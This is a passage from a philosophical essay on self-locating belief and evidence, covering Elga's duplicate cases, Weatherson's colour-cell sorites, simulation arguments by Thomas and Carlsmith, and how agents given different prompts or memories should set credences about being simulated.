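An externalist can reply that the demon's victim is merely blameless, and that we mistake this for justification. Silins answers that when Barry seems to see a dial and has no reason for doubt, he is clearly not justified in believing that there is no dial. If he is not justified in believing that there is one either, he must be justified in suspending judgment, but suspending judgment would be odd when a dial seems to be in plain view. So he is justified in believing that the dial is there, just as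 Gary is.

This shows at most that internal twins are justified in holding the same outright beliefs. An externalist might accept that but deny that they are justified to the same degree. Even so, once Dup has read the Philosophy Defense Force's message, he is surely not justified in believing outright that he is on the moon. If twins are justified in the same outright beliefs, neither is Dr. Evil.

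Silins has some sympathy with externalism, and he claims only that intuitions about twins give some reason to accept internalism. He also denies that externalists are better placed to answer sceptics. Externalists can say that Gary sees his hands and so has evidence that he is not a brain in a vat, but they cannot say this about Barry. Either Barry is not justified in believing that he has hands, which conflicts with the intuition about twins, or something else justifies him, and an internalist can say the same thing justifies Gary.

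### What the shared evidence might be

Even if Dr. Evil and Dup have the same evidence, it matters what that evidence consists of. Dutant and Littlejohn distinguish two kinds of internalist. Classical internalists identify evidence with experiences, or with facts about them, such as the fact that there *seems* to be lunar dust outside the window. Worldly internalists say that the evidence can be that there *is* lunar dust outside. They allow evidence to be false, so on their view a brain in a vat can have this evidence too.

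Worldly internalism would undermine INDIFFERENCE. Suppose both men's evidence includes the proposition that there is lunar dust outside, and each updates by taking it to be true. Each then rules out every location without lunar dust outside, including Dup's. As a result, each becomes certain that he is Dr. Evil, even though the two share all their evidence. To avoid this, Elga needs either the classical view or a rule based on how likely the occupant of a location would be to *have* the evidence, whether or not it is true there.

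Dutant and Littlejohn base their own objection to false evidence on the Penrose triangle, an impossible figure whose left side seems closer than the bottom, the bottom closer than the right, and the right closer than the left. If each appearance gave the viewer a proposition about the world as evidence, the evidence would be contradictory, and since a contradiction entails everything, it would support every hypothesis. They suggest that internalists may do better to treat evidence as states of mind, which are neither true nor false.

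In COMA, a coin toss determines whether Al or his duplicate wakes. Weatherson also worries that Al might not know whether internalism about evidence is true. If it is false, Al's memories may be evidence that he is Al and hence that the coin landed heads. Elga therefore has to reject externalism and also deny that Al may reasonably be unsure about it. Weatherson takes this as a further reason to give Al a range of credences in heads.

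The other worry is that Al notices things on waking that he could not have predicted, such as a colour, a pain, or a passing thought about kidneys, and he does not know that they are irrelevant to whether he is Al. Elga can reply that the duplicate would have woken to the same colours, pains and thoughts, so they do not favour either man. This reply relies on a stipulation about the case, and it works only if the copy would be exact.

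### How much a simulation argument needs internalism

In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) takes up the same dispute on a larger scale, arguing that each of us is much more likely to be simulated than to be an unsimulated person at the "ground level" of reality. His main premise is that, if I am unsimulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in my reference class is high. My reference class is the set of observers among whom I treat myself as a random member, and Thomas uses people on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

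The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people can be high even if there are probably no simulations. Suppose that, if I am unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that the class contains no simulated people and a 10% chance that it contains 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The relative probabilities are 9 that I am unsimulated in a world without simulations, 1 that I am unsimulated in a world with them, and 100 that I am simulated. The odds that I am simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one.

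The odds hold only if I have no other strong evidence against being simulated, and on Williamson's view I may have some. If I am unsimulated, I ordinarily count as knowing that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. It would be easier to simulate a small inhabited part of such a world and fake the rest than to simulate all of it. Thomas therefore faces a dilemma about whether to include this fact in the reference class. If he includes it, and only one simulated world in a thousand is really vast and mostly lifeless, the expected ratio falls from 10 to 0.01. If he leaves it out, I still have it as evidence that I am unsimulated.

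Thomas offers three ways out. The first is to accept internalism. My evidence is then only that the universe *appears* vast, as it does to many simulated people. The second keeps Williamson's theory but denies that I know the universe is vast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly suggested that if most people were simulated, illusions would be so common that nobody could trust appearances. Thomas cannot assume that most people are simulated, but he can argue that appearances make it very likely that I am, and that this likelihood is enough to prevent me from knowing that the universe is vast. He calls this position defensible but says he has no compelling argument for it.

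The third way is to concede that an unsimulated person may have evidence that strongly supports being unsimulated, but to argue that they would be in a poor position to tell that they have it. It may therefore be reasonable for their credences not to match that evidence. Thomas would prefer to keep an externalist conception of evidence, so he has reason to hope that one of the last two ways works.

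The second way out fits Dr. Evil better than it fits Thomas's own case, because Dr. Evil has learned from an infallible source that his duplicate exists, while Thomas has only an estimate of how many simulations there might be. Silins remarks that nobody can know there is a dial in the room if the place is full of fake dials, and the Philosophy Defense Force has built a fake battlestation with a fake Dr. Evil in it. A follower of Williamson could therefore say that Dr. Evil knew he was on the moon but lost that knowledge when he read the message.

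| Theory of evidence | Locations open to Dr. Evil | Locations open to Dup |
|---|---|---|
| Classical internalism | the moon and the laboratory | the moon and the laboratory |
| Worldly internalism, if both take the shared evidence to be true | the moon | the moon |
| Evidence is what one knows, and Dr. Evil still knows where he is | the moon | the moon and the laboratory |
| Evidence is what one knows, and the message has destroyed that knowledge | the moon and the laboratory | the moon and the laboratory |

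Externalism threatens INDIFFERENCE in Newcomb's problem only if the agent still knows that she is real after learning how the predictor works. Some facts would not help her even then. Weatherson objected to Bostrom in 2003 that he has eyeballs, and Thomas reports that Bostrom and David Chalmers replied that people in a rich enough simulation have eyeballs too. When simulated people say "eyeballs", the word refers to whatever visual organs they have. Likewise, an agent who knows that there are boxes on a table in front of her may know nothing that a simulated agent doesn't.

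### A thousand coloured cells

The problem of long series arises even for committed internalists. Weatherson illustrates it with Dakota, an epistemology student whom Dr. Evil has kidnapped and duplicated 999 times. He has put the thousand Dakotas in cells numbered 0 to 999 and lost track of which one is the original. The wall colours go round the colour circle in tiny steps, from green in cell 0 through blue in cell 250, red in cell 500 and yellow in cell 750 to almost the same green in cell 999. Nobody can tell the colours of neighbouring cells apart. One Dakota sits in a bright green room, knows all this and wonders which cell she is in.

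Let *c*(*n*) be her credence that she is in cell *n*. The thousand cells are in the same possible world, and the Dakotas in them have the same apparent memories. If neighbouring cells also look the same, INDIFFERENCE applies to each pair of neighbours:

*c*(0) = *c*(1), *c*(1) = *c*(2), and so on up to *c*(998) = *c*(999).

All thousand credences are therefore equal, and since they must add up to 1, each is 1/1000. Dakota should then think her walls are as likely to be red as green. But she can see that they are green, so *c*(500) should be 0. If *c*(500) is 0, the chain makes every other credence 0 as well, although she is certain that she is in one of the cells.

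The problem is that equality is transitive, meaning that if *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*, but being hard to tell apart doesn't seem to be. Elga's own cases avoid this problem because Dr. Evil and Dup match exactly, as do O'Leary's two awakenings. Weatherson mentions two ways to repair the principle and thinks both are perfectly defensible.

### Could neighbouring cells look different after all?

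The first repair comes from Delia Graff Fara's *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001), which argues that looking the same *is* transitive. If every pair of neighbouring cells from 0 to 500 looked the same, cell 0 would look the same as cell 500, which it plainly doesn't. So at least one pair of neighbours must look different, and the chain of equal credences breaks there. If such breaks divided the circle into blocks of ten matching cells, for example, Dakota would have credence 1/10 in each cell of her own block.

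Fara's main reason is that two claims about any pair of things that look the same seem obviously true. The first is that both members of the pair share a single appearance, and the second is that neither can look red unless the other does too. If a row of patches began with a red-looking patch and ended with an orange-looking one, and each patch looked the same as the next, the second claim would imply that the orange-looking patch also looks red. She had already developed this argument in her doctoral thesis, *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997), which she wrote as Delia Graff.

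The thesis also describes an observer with very coarse vision, who cannot distinguish the positions of two clock hands unless they are more than 90 degrees apart. A translucent red hand points to twelve, a yellow one to two and a blue one to four. The red and yellow hands should look to be in the same place, as a single orange hand, and so should the yellow and blue hands, as a single green one. But the red and blue hands look to be in different places, so the yellow hand would have to look to be in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer is possible. The same reasoning would make ordinary people impossible if their vision worked this way with a smaller threshold.

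Everyday experience seems to contradict this. In *Looks Non-transitive!*, Chuard and Corry describe a shopper choosing paint who can't tell the first chip of beige from the second, or the second from the third, but can tell the first from the third. Graff, following Frank Jackson, answers that if the shopper compares the chips in pairs, the middle chip may look slightly different beside the first than beside the third, just as a person's height can change between two measurements.

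Chuard and Corry object that the claim about red doesn't require transitivity in every case. Three neighbouring patches might all look red even though the first and third look different. They also point out that Fara only needs to deny that a series can run from red to orange with every pair of neighbours looking the same. Transitivity could still fail for three patches somewhere in the series.

INDIFFERENCE requires looking the same to be transitive across all cells, and a failure among just three is enough to cause a problem for Dakota. Suppose cell 5 looks the same as cell 6 and cell 6 looks the same as cell 7, but cells 5 and 7 look different. INDIFFERENCE then requires *c*(5) = *c*(6) = *c*(7). If Dakota is in cell 5 and can tell that she is not in cell 7, then *c*(7) = 0, so her credence that she is in cell 5 must also be 0, even though she is there.

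Opponents of Fara also appeal to the limits of our powers of discrimination. Crispin Wright argued that looking the same cannot be transitive, because a series of changes too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In her thesis, Fara replies that we cannot be sure that any change really looks continuous. A colour spectrum that seems smooth might look like a million thin stripes, each slightly different from the next, without our realising it. *Perceptual indiscriminability*, a reply to Fara, defends Wright's proof and his assumption that our powers of discrimination are finite, and argues that she misunderstood what he meant by a continuous-looking change.

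Even if Fara is right, her result does not obviously help Dakota. On Fara's thesis, looking the same is relative to one observer, whereas the cells have a thousand observers who each see only one room. Farkas's *Indiscriminability and sameness of appearance* defines a relation that can link different people's experiences. Two experiences are *fitting* if they involve the same phenomenal properties, roughly the same ways for things to appear. This relation is transitive by definition, since it consists in having the same properties.

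But two experiences can fail to fit even when the people having them cannot tell. Graff allows for this in the example of a friend who has lightened her hair. Her hair looked different all along, but you noticed only when she pointed it out, so the failure was cognitive and not visual. Similarly, Dakota, alone in cell 0, might have an experience slightly different from the one in cell 1 and still be unable to rule out being in cell 1. If "indistinguishable" means *feeling the same*, INDIFFERENCE does not apply to the two cells, although both are still candidate locations. If it means *impossible to tell apart*, Weatherson's chain arises again.

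### Indistinguishable from the same things

Weatherson borrows his second repair from Nelson Goodman. He keeps the assumption that neighbours are indistinguishable and changes the definition of similarity. Two centered worlds count as similar if they belong to the same possible world and are indistinguishable from *the same predicaments*, where a predicament is a complete way of being situated. This relation is transitive, because if *a* and *b* have the same list of indistinguishable predicaments, and so do *b* and *c*, then so do *a* and *c*.

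Suppose for simplicity that each cell is indistinguishable only from itself and its two neighbours. The list of cells indistinguishable from cell 0 is then 999, 0 and 1, and the list for cell 1 is 0, 1 and 2. The lists differ, so cells 0 and 1 are not similar, and neither are any other two neighbours. INDIFFERENCE therefore no longer requires any of the equalities in the chain, and the paradox disappears. Weatherson replies to the charge that this change is ad hoc by saying that it is the most natural way to make similarity transitive, once we see that similarity has to be transitive.

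The drawback is that INDIFFERENCE no longer applies to the cells that Dakota needs to compare. In cell 0, she still cannot rule out being in cell 1 or cell 999, but none of the three cells is similar to any other. She could have credence 0.98 in cell 0 and 0.01 in each of its neighbours without violating the principle. Dr. Evil could exploit this in his dispute with the Philosophy Defense Force. If Dup's walls were one imperceptible shade greener than his own, INDIFFERENCE would no longer require him to take seriously the possibility that he is Dup, even though he could tell the two stations apart no better than before.

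Michael Dummett made a related complaint about Goodman's original criterion for the identity of phenomenal qualities, and Graff's thesis applies it to the observer of the clock. However close two hands are, one can place a third hand less than 90 degrees from one of them and more than 90 degrees from the other. The criterion therefore counts the first two hands as having different phenomenal positions, so the coarse observer has infinitely many of them. The same method separates almost any two similar shades.

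It also matters which predicaments go on the lists. If only existing cells count and Dr. Evil has built only cells 0 and 1, each is indistinguishable from both, so they are similar and deserve equal credence. If he then adds cell 2 in another building, it goes on the list for cell 1 but not on the list for cell 0. INDIFFERENCE then stops applying to cells 0 and 1, even though Dakota can tell them apart no better than before. If merely possible cells also count, cells 0 and 1 were never similar.

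### Perception as a noisy signal

The likelihoods in the updating rule handle near matches better than INDIFFERENCE does. Benj Hellie (2005) attributes our imprecise perception of colour to noise in perception itself, and argues that this noise produces apparent violations of transitivity. The following model is an illustration and does not come from Hellie or Weatherson.

Suppose the colour of a cell doesn't fix exactly what its occupant experiences. The walls of cell *n* give the occupant an internal signal of *n* − 1, *n* or *n* + 1, each with equal chance. The numbering wraps round, so cell 0 gives signal 999, 0 or 1. Dakota's signal is her evidence about the colour. Before she looks at the walls, she follows INDIFFERENCE, which applies to people who match exactly, and gives each cell equal weight. She then looks and receives signal 0.

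| Cell | Prior weight | Probability that its occupant gets signal 0 | Product | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 998 | 1/1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 999 | 1/1000 | 1/3 | 1/3000 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/1000 | 1/3 | 1/3000 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/1000 | 1/3 | 1/3000 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dakota is certain that her walls are some shade of green, but she cannot tell which of three neighbouring cells she is in. She gives each of the three a credence of one third and gives 995 other cells 0. Theorists who first settle the credence in each possible world and then divide it among the matching locations also give each of the three cells one third, because the cells are symmetrically placed.

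In this model, Dakota often can't tell neighbouring cells apart. Cells 1 and 2 can both produce signals 1 and 2, and anyone who receives either signal has equal credence in the two cells. But signal 0 can come from cell 1 and not from cell 2, so a Dakota who receives it has credence 1/3 in cell 1 and zero in cell 2. Weatherson's chain assumes that neighbouring cells deserve equal credence whatever Dakota's evidence is, but in the model no signal gives every pair of neighbours equal credence.

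The equal thirds depend on how the noise is distributed. If each cell produced the signal with its own number half the time and each neighbouring signal a quarter of the time, Dakota's credences after signal 0 would be 1/4 in cell 999, 1/2 in cell 0 and 1/4 in cell 1. She could not rule out any of the three cells, but she would have reason to favour cell 0.

Having the same signal is transitive, so the model also gives INDIFFERENCE a relation it can use. If the Dakotas in cells 999 and 1 both receive signal 0, their evidence matches exactly, which is the match that matters, even though their walls differ by two steps. If the Dakota in cell 0 receives signal 1, her evidence matches neither of theirs, even though her walls are the colour that signal 0 most naturally suggests.

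Replacing cells with signals does not rebuild the paradox. Signals 0 and 1, like every other neighbouring pair, might feel so alike that Dakota cannot say which one she has. But her credences under the rule depend on the signal she actually has, whether or not she can name it. The rule never requires her to treat neighbouring signals as equivalent, so no new chain starts.

This means that she can have a piece of evidence without being able to work out exactly what it is. Silins calls the opposite claim Transparency: a person who is alert and has the necessary concepts can always know whether a given proposition is part of their evidence. Williamson rejects it, and Silins notes that internalists can reject it too. An internalist who accepts the noisy model still holds that exact duplicates share their evidence, but also has to accept that two Dakotas can have different evidence, and so ought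 to have different credences, even when neither could detect the difference by introspection.

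## Copies given different inputs or a changed prompt

Dakota is in doubt because she cannot tell neighbouring shades of green apart. Written words are easier to distinguish. An agent that reads the letter A knows that it is not reading B, so if its copy reads B, the two have different evidence. This difference removes the agent's doubt about being the copy only if the agent knows which of them reads which letter.

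### Three ways of assigning two prompts

Suppose a software agent keeps no memories between runs, so its only evidence is its prompt, the text it receives as input. A predictor runs the program once as the real agent and once as a simulation. The prompt ends with either A or B, and it explains this setup and how the predictor assigns the letters. The agent gives equal prior weight to being real and being the simulation, and it reads A.

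In the *fixed* arrangement, the real agent always reads A and the simulation always reads B, so an agent who reads A has credence 0 that it is the simulation.

In the *coin-toss* arrangement, the real agent reads A and the simulation reads B if a fair coin lands heads, and they swap inputs if it lands tails. The agent cannot tell how the coin landed, so its credence in being the simulation is 1/2.

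In the *simulation-only* arrangement, the real agent always reads B. The simulation reads A once in a hundred runs and B otherwise. An agent that reads A is certainly the simulation, no matter how rarely the predictor uses that letter.

| Arrangement | Real agent: prior weight × chance of reading A | Simulation: prior weight × chance of reading A | Credence in being the simulation after reading A |
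|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Coin-toss | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Simulation-only | 1/2 × 0 = 0 | 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200 | 1 |

In the coin-toss arrangement, the real agent and the simulation never have the same evidence, whichever way the coin lands. The agent is still unsure which it is, because it could be the real agent in a world where the coin landed heads or the simulation in a world where it landed tails. INDIFFERENCE applies only to locations within one world, so it does not directly settle how to divide credence between these two possibilities.

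This is the either-or information that Al had in COMA, and the same dispute arises. An agent that starts out 90% confident of being real will be 90% confident of heads if it reads A, and 90% confident of tails if it reads B, even though it knows the coin is fair. Anyone who rejects equal prior weights has to accept this result. Theorists who first assign a credence to each possible world get 1/2 directly, since each world contains exactly one reader of A.

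An agent may also be unsure which arrangement the predictor uses. Suppose the agent gives credence 0.8 to the fixed arrangement and 0.2 to the coin toss. After reading A, its credence in being the simulation is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1. Reading A is evidence against being the simulation only to the extent that the agent trusts its information about who reads which letter.

A slightly altered prompt works the same way. If 10% of real prompts contain a spelling mistake and 30% of simulated prompts do, an agent that finds a mistake should have credence 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 3/4 in being the simulation. An agent that finds none should have credence 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) = 7/16.

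### Numbers on hands and tentacle arms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses similar cases to examine simulation arguments like Thomas's. In one, you wake in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. According to a sign, a man named Bob created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person and put them all in white rooms with identical signs. He then drew the numbers 1 to 10 from a hat and wrote a different one on each person's hand.

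You are the only one of the ten people with a 3, so nobody else has your evidence. Carlsmith still thinks that if the sign is true, and nine of the ten are simulated, your credence in being simulated should be about 90%. Each person had the same chance of getting the 3, so having it is no evidence about whether you are simulated. He needs only a principle weaker than exactly equal credences, which is that in a case like this it would be unreasonable to be very confident that you are the one unsimulated person.

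In another case, the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacle arms, the unsimulated person is human, and the sign tells everyone this. If you look down and see human arms, Carlsmith puts your credence in being simulated, given that the sign is true, at roughly 0. The tentacles work like the fixed arrangement because the sign tells every reader which body goes with which kind of person, whereas Bob's numbers work like the coin toss.

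### Drawing a map from one's own bookshelf

To see which case our own situation resembles, Carlsmith imagines that humanity's descendants will run a great many detailed simulations of the 21st century. Their records will be patchy, so no simulated person will have exactly the books on Carlsmith's shelf. He draws a map of the world, starting with what he sees, a man named Joe in a room with those books, and then adding California, the Earth and its future. He notes on the map that nobody in the future simulations has Joe's books, so when he looks for himself on it, the only place that fits is Joe's room.

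Carlsmith calls an argument Type 1 if it is meant to show that, on your own account of the world, you don't know where you are. He thinks such arguments fail in this case because the simulated people on the map, like the squid-people, have different evidence from his, so he can tell where he is.

Carlsmith is reluctant to treat details of his experience, such as his bookshelf, as evidence that he isn't simulated. In his example, a scientist in a white room plans to press a red button that will create nine simulated people, each with experiences exactly like the scientist's own in that room. The scientist should be about 90% confident of being simulated. Now suppose the scanner cannot reproduce the random specks of light in the scientist's visual field. The scientist could point to one speck and conclude that, since no simulation will contain it, they aren't simulated. Carlsmith finds this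 silly. He thinks the scientist's credence should hardly change on learning that the scanner now copies the specks too.

The speck fails as evidence for the same reason that the letter A does in the coin-toss arrangement. The scientist knows that the real person and the simulated people see different specks, and which speck is in view, but not whether the real person sees that one. Carlsmith's note that nobody in the simulations has his books has the same weakness, because he could write it only after placing himself outside the simulations. A simulated Joe with different books would draw the same kind of map and write the same kind of note.

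### From one map to many

Carlsmith prefers an argument he calls Type 2, which starts from the credences it would be reasonable to have before seeing anything. He imagines a guardian angel, Bertha, talking to a soul waiting to be born. She says that the world will contain one real 21st century and one realistic simulation of it, and that a man named Joe will see a particular bookshelf in one of them. She asks whether Joe is more likely to be in the real one. The soul finds nothing about the books that favors either answer and judges the two equally likely. Joe is then born, sees the books and hears that his government will run one such simulation. Bertha reminds him that he began with equal credence in the world where he is real and the world where he is simulated, and that both contain everything he has seen.

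With nine simulations there are ten possible worlds to compare: one where the bookshelf is in the real 21st century, and nine where it is in a different simulation. If all ten deserve equal prior credence, being real can receive at most a tenth of the total credence. If Joe has 5% credence that he is real in such a world, he must have at least 45% credence that he is simulated.

The argument also applies when the differences are much larger than a few books. Suppose everyone expects humanity to simulate only squid-people, who will mistakenly believe that they will one day run simulations themselves. Each human can see that they are not a squid. Bertha would ask whether humans are any more likely to be the species that simulates than a simulated species with a similar false belief. If they are not, having human arms gives them no more reason to think they are not simulated than the bookshelf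 does. Bob's sign did give its human reader such a reason, because the squid-people read it too and learned that they were simulated.

This treatment of the squid case is harder to accept than the treatment of the specks, and Carlsmith is less sure of it. The argument requires comparable credence in similarly structured worlds, but whether two worlds count as similar depends on how one describes them. He compares this to a puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, a cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides under six inches. If all face areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4. Judgments about which species gets simulated, or how happy simulated people tend to be, could depend on the description in the same way.

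He also worries that large numbers of simulations will outweigh all other considerations. Suppose you think a world in which humans simulate squid-people is ten times as likely as any one world in which your own observations occur inside a simulation. If there are 1,000 simulations, there are 1,000 worlds of the second kind, and together they are 100 times as likely as the first. You should therefore be about 100 times as confident that you are simulated as that you are real.

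With large enough numbers, the same reasoning could convince people that they are simulated even when all their science indicates that simulations are impossible, because some civilisation might be simulating a vast number of people with the same science. Carlsmith notes that one can resist this conclusion by giving extremely low prior credence to worlds with many more observers, since their structure differs from that of smaller worlds. He remains wary of the argument and suggests that a person in a truly strange situation may have to estimate priors directly rather than rely on symmetry.

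Predictors are easier to deal with than future civilisations because, when a coin or a random draw assigns the inputs, the problem specifies the chances and nobody has to decide which worlds are similar in structure.

### One input in a million

Someone who wants to simulate a distant agent may have no idea what the agent is reading. Suppose the real agent's input is one of a million equally likely texts. The simulating party runs 1,000 simulations and gives each one a text drawn at random from the same million. The agent knows this and reads a particular text, *e*.

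Each simulation has one chance in a million of reading *e*, so the expected number that match the agent is 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001, and almost certainly none do. This shouldn't make the agent sure that it is real, because the real agent also had only one chance in a million of reading *e*.

Generalised Thirding makes credence in a location proportional to the expected number of agents in it. The main model in which Cooper and colleagues apply this rule does not specify what agents observe at each location, but one can extend the rule by counting only agents who read *e*. The expected number of agents who read it is 0.001 for simulations and 0.000001 for real agents, so the odds of being a simulation are 1,000 to 1, the same as before the agent read anything.

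Treating *e* as fixed in advance gives a very different answer. The agent then assumes that the real agent reads *e* and asks only how many simulations are likely to read it too. There is one real reader and an expected 0.001 simulated readers, so the odds of being a simulation are 0.001 to 1.

The two calculations differ because the fixed-evidence calculation leaves out worlds in which a simulation reads *e* and the real agent reads something else. These worlds contain all but a millionth of the expected simulated readers of *e*. The agent is justified in leaving them out only if it already knows that the real agent reads *e*.

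Thomas proves a result that helps explain the gap. If someone knows only that they belong to some reference class, their odds of being simulated are *at least* the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in that class, given that they are unsimulated. If the class contains only readers of *e*, the expected ratio is 0.001, so the odds are at least 0.001 to 1. If it contains readers of any of the million texts, the ratio is 1,000, so the odds are at least 1,000 to 1. Both bounds are true, but the first is too weak to be much use. Thomas allows the wider class only if the rest of the person's evidence is irrelevant to whether they are simulated. That condition holds here because the same lottery assigns every text.

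Two more arguments support the figure of 1,000 to 1. First, if the agent reasoned from fixed evidence, it would switch from being almost sure that it is simulated to almost sure that it is real, whichever text it read. It could foresee this before reading, so it would have no reason to wait for the text before switching. Second, if all 1,001 agents reasoned this way, 1,000 of them would be wrong.

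The case for fixed evidence is stronger outside such tidy examples. A person usually learns about the distant party from the same experiences that she would have to treat as her lottery ticket, rather than learning the lottery's rules before she sees the ticket. If she starts with her surroundings and works outwards, as Carlsmith did with his map, she describes a world in which a real person has her experiences and the simulated people almost certainly don't. She may also doubt that she could ever estimate how likely a real person was to have a life like hers. But the fixed-evidence calculation sets that chance to 1, which is different from declining to estimate it.

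More generally, suppose there are *N* simulations, each with chance *s* of reading *e*, and the real agent has chance *r* of reading it. With equal weight for every agent, the odds of being a simulation are

*N* × *s* ÷ *r* to 1.

| Chance that the real agent reads *e* | Chance that each of 1,000 simulations reads *e* | Odds of being a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
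| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 to 1 |

In the last row, fixed-evidence reasoning is correct. For example, the agent might know that the real agent will receive a particular published document, while the distant party picks texts at random because it has never seen that document.

The formula also covers evidence that seems more relevant to simulation than a random text. Thomas describes a ground-level world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more, so about 99% of all worlds contain no simulations. If every world has the same population, the odds that you are simulated start at 10,100 to 1. Finding a secret laboratory that runs whole simulated worlds lowers the odds to 100 to 1, because only the ground-level world and the first 100 simulated worlds could contain one. You are still probably simulated, but your discovery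 is evidence against it.

Theories disagree more when the agent does not know whether the distant party runs any simulations. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it runs 1,000 and a 99% chance that it runs none. On Generalised Thirding, the expected number of simulations is ten for each real agent, so the odds of being simulated are 10 to 1. Some theorists think that finding oneself reading a random text is no evidence about how many simulations exist. They stay 1% confident that the simulations exist, so their credence in being simulated is just under 1%.

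Carlsmith objects to Thomas's simulation argument on similar grounds. He accepts that in a world full of simulations one is probably simulated, but thinks this may be a reason to lower the credence that both the simulations exist and one is real. The theorists who stay at 1% do this, lowering that credence from 1% to about 0.001%. The number of possible texts makes no difference to this dispute, because every agent has the same chance of reading each one.

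### Scenes that never happen

A predictor sometimes has to simulate a situation that the real agent will never face. This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $10,000 in the big box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box whether the big one was full or empty. To find out, the predictor runs two simulations, one with the big box full and one with it empty. The real agent sees only one of these scenes, and the simulated agents' choices determine which.

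What the agent can infer therefore depends on its own plans. The table assumes that the agent knows the set-up, is sure that all three versions of it follow the same plan, and thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or a matching simulation.

| The agent's plan | What the real agent sees | Credence in being simulated on seeing a full box | Credence in being simulated on seeing an empty box |
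|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave the small box | A full box | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always take the small box | An empty box | 1 | 1/2 |

An agent that plans to always leave the small box and sees an empty big box can be sure that it is simulated, like a program that reads A in the simulation-only arrangement. It also has a causal reason to keep to its plan, because taking the $1,000 would make the predictor leave the real big box empty. If the agent sees a full box, it has credence 1/2 that it is simulated. Leaving the small box is then better by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $4,500, provided that the simulated agent cares about the real one's money.

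The opposite plan is also stable. If the agent expects its other versions to take the small box, then leaving that box behind in one simulation will not fill the real big box, because the agent in the other simulation will take the small one. An agent that sees an empty big box might as well take the $1,000 in case it is the real agent.

An agent that knows it is simulated still can't determine what to do unless it also knows how the predictor will use the result. An agent facing an impossible scene might wonder whether the predictor is preparing the opposite game, in which it fills the big box only for agents who would take the $1,000. If the agent thinks the two games are equally likely and the stakes are the same, its reasons for taking the small box and for leaving it cancel out.

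### What a truthful predictor can tell its simulation

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor tells the agent that the prediction is already made. If the predictor tells a simulation that the money is already in the box, that is false of the real box, which the predictor will not fill until it has seen the simulated choice. An agent that trusts the predictor completely could therefore infer from the announcement that the prediction is over and that it is real, in which case a causal reasoner should take both boxes.

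This inference depends on whether the predictor is also truthful with its simulations. If it is, the simulation never receives the announcement, and the prompts follow the fixed arrangement. If the predictor is truthful only with real people, both agents receive the same words and neither can tell which it is. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the predictor is truthful with simulations too. When it reads the announcement, it multiplies the 1/2 prior for each agent by the chance that agent would receive the announcement. This gives 1/2 × 1 for the real agent and 1/2 × 0.1 for the simulation, so its credence in being the simulation is 1/11, or about 9%. Theorists who first settle the credence in each world, then divide it among the agents there who receive the announcement, put it at 5%.

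A predictor might also try to stay truthful by choosing words that fit the simulated scene. Bostrom and Chalmers's point about simulated eyeballs suggests that the word "box" refers to the simulated box when a simulated agent hears it. If that box already contains simulated money, the announcement is true in the agent's language. This approach works less well for the claim that the predictor has already finished predicting the listener's choice. If only one simulation ever runs and the choice in it is still to come, that claim is false whether its words refer to simulated or real things.

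A message about its reader's location is not evidence of that location if readers in every possible location would see the same message. Carlsmith imagines a sign with two claims. The first is that Bob created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, all with identical observations, and the second is that *you* are the unsimulated one. If the first claim is true, ten people are reading the second, and it is false for nine of them. A reader who accepts the first claim should therefore give the second no weight, because they would see it whichever of the ten they were.

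The easiest solution for an honest predictor is to send a message that is true whether or not its recipient is simulated. For example, it could say that either this is a simulation it is running to predict the agent or it has already made its prediction. This misleads nobody and leaves the agent as unsure as before about whether it is in a simulation.

Elga takes the same care with the Philosophy Defense Force's message, since Dup has to receive the same letter as Dr. Evil. The Force begins the letter "Dear Sir" and apologises for being impersonal, explaining that the letter's purpose prevents it from using the reader's name. Beginning with "Dear Dr. Evil" would have misled Dup. Dr. Evil, knowing that the Force does not mislead anyone, could then have concluded from the name that he was on the moon and carried on with his plan.

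The rest of the letter also does not tell the reader who he is. It describes Dr. Evil and Dup in the third person and threatens to torture Dup, not "you". It can truthfully state that both men are reading it at that moment. A predictor that runs its simulation on Monday and meets the real agent on Tuesday could not truthfully write this. It would have to write that both agents read the message at some time, without giving the date.

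## Copies with missing or false memories

Dr. Evil and Dup read the same letter and seem to remember the same childhood, although only one of them lived it. An apparent memory is part of a person's total evidence whether or not it is accurate, and Elga uses the word "memory" to include misleading ones. A reader of the letter therefore has to ask who would *seem* to remember that childhood in order to list the candidate locations.

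### When a memory deserves trust

People can normally rely on their memories. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, you can conclude that nobody did. Elga, who gives this example, points out that the conclusion depends on your other beliefs. If you were sure that tickling makes so little impression on you that you would have forgotten it by now, your lack of a memory would give you no reason to think that nobody had tickled you.

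The updating rule gives the same result. Suppose you start with equal credence that someone tickled you and that nobody did. If you would remember being tickled nine times in ten, having no memory of it lowers your credence that it happened from 1/2 to 1/11. If you would always forget it, your credence stays at 1/2.

Elga considers the objection "trust your memories" twice, once for O'Leary and once for Al in COMA, where a coin toss determines whether Al or his duplicate wakes. Al remembers being Al as a child. According to the objection, he should trust those memories, conclude that he is Al, and infer that the coin landed heads.

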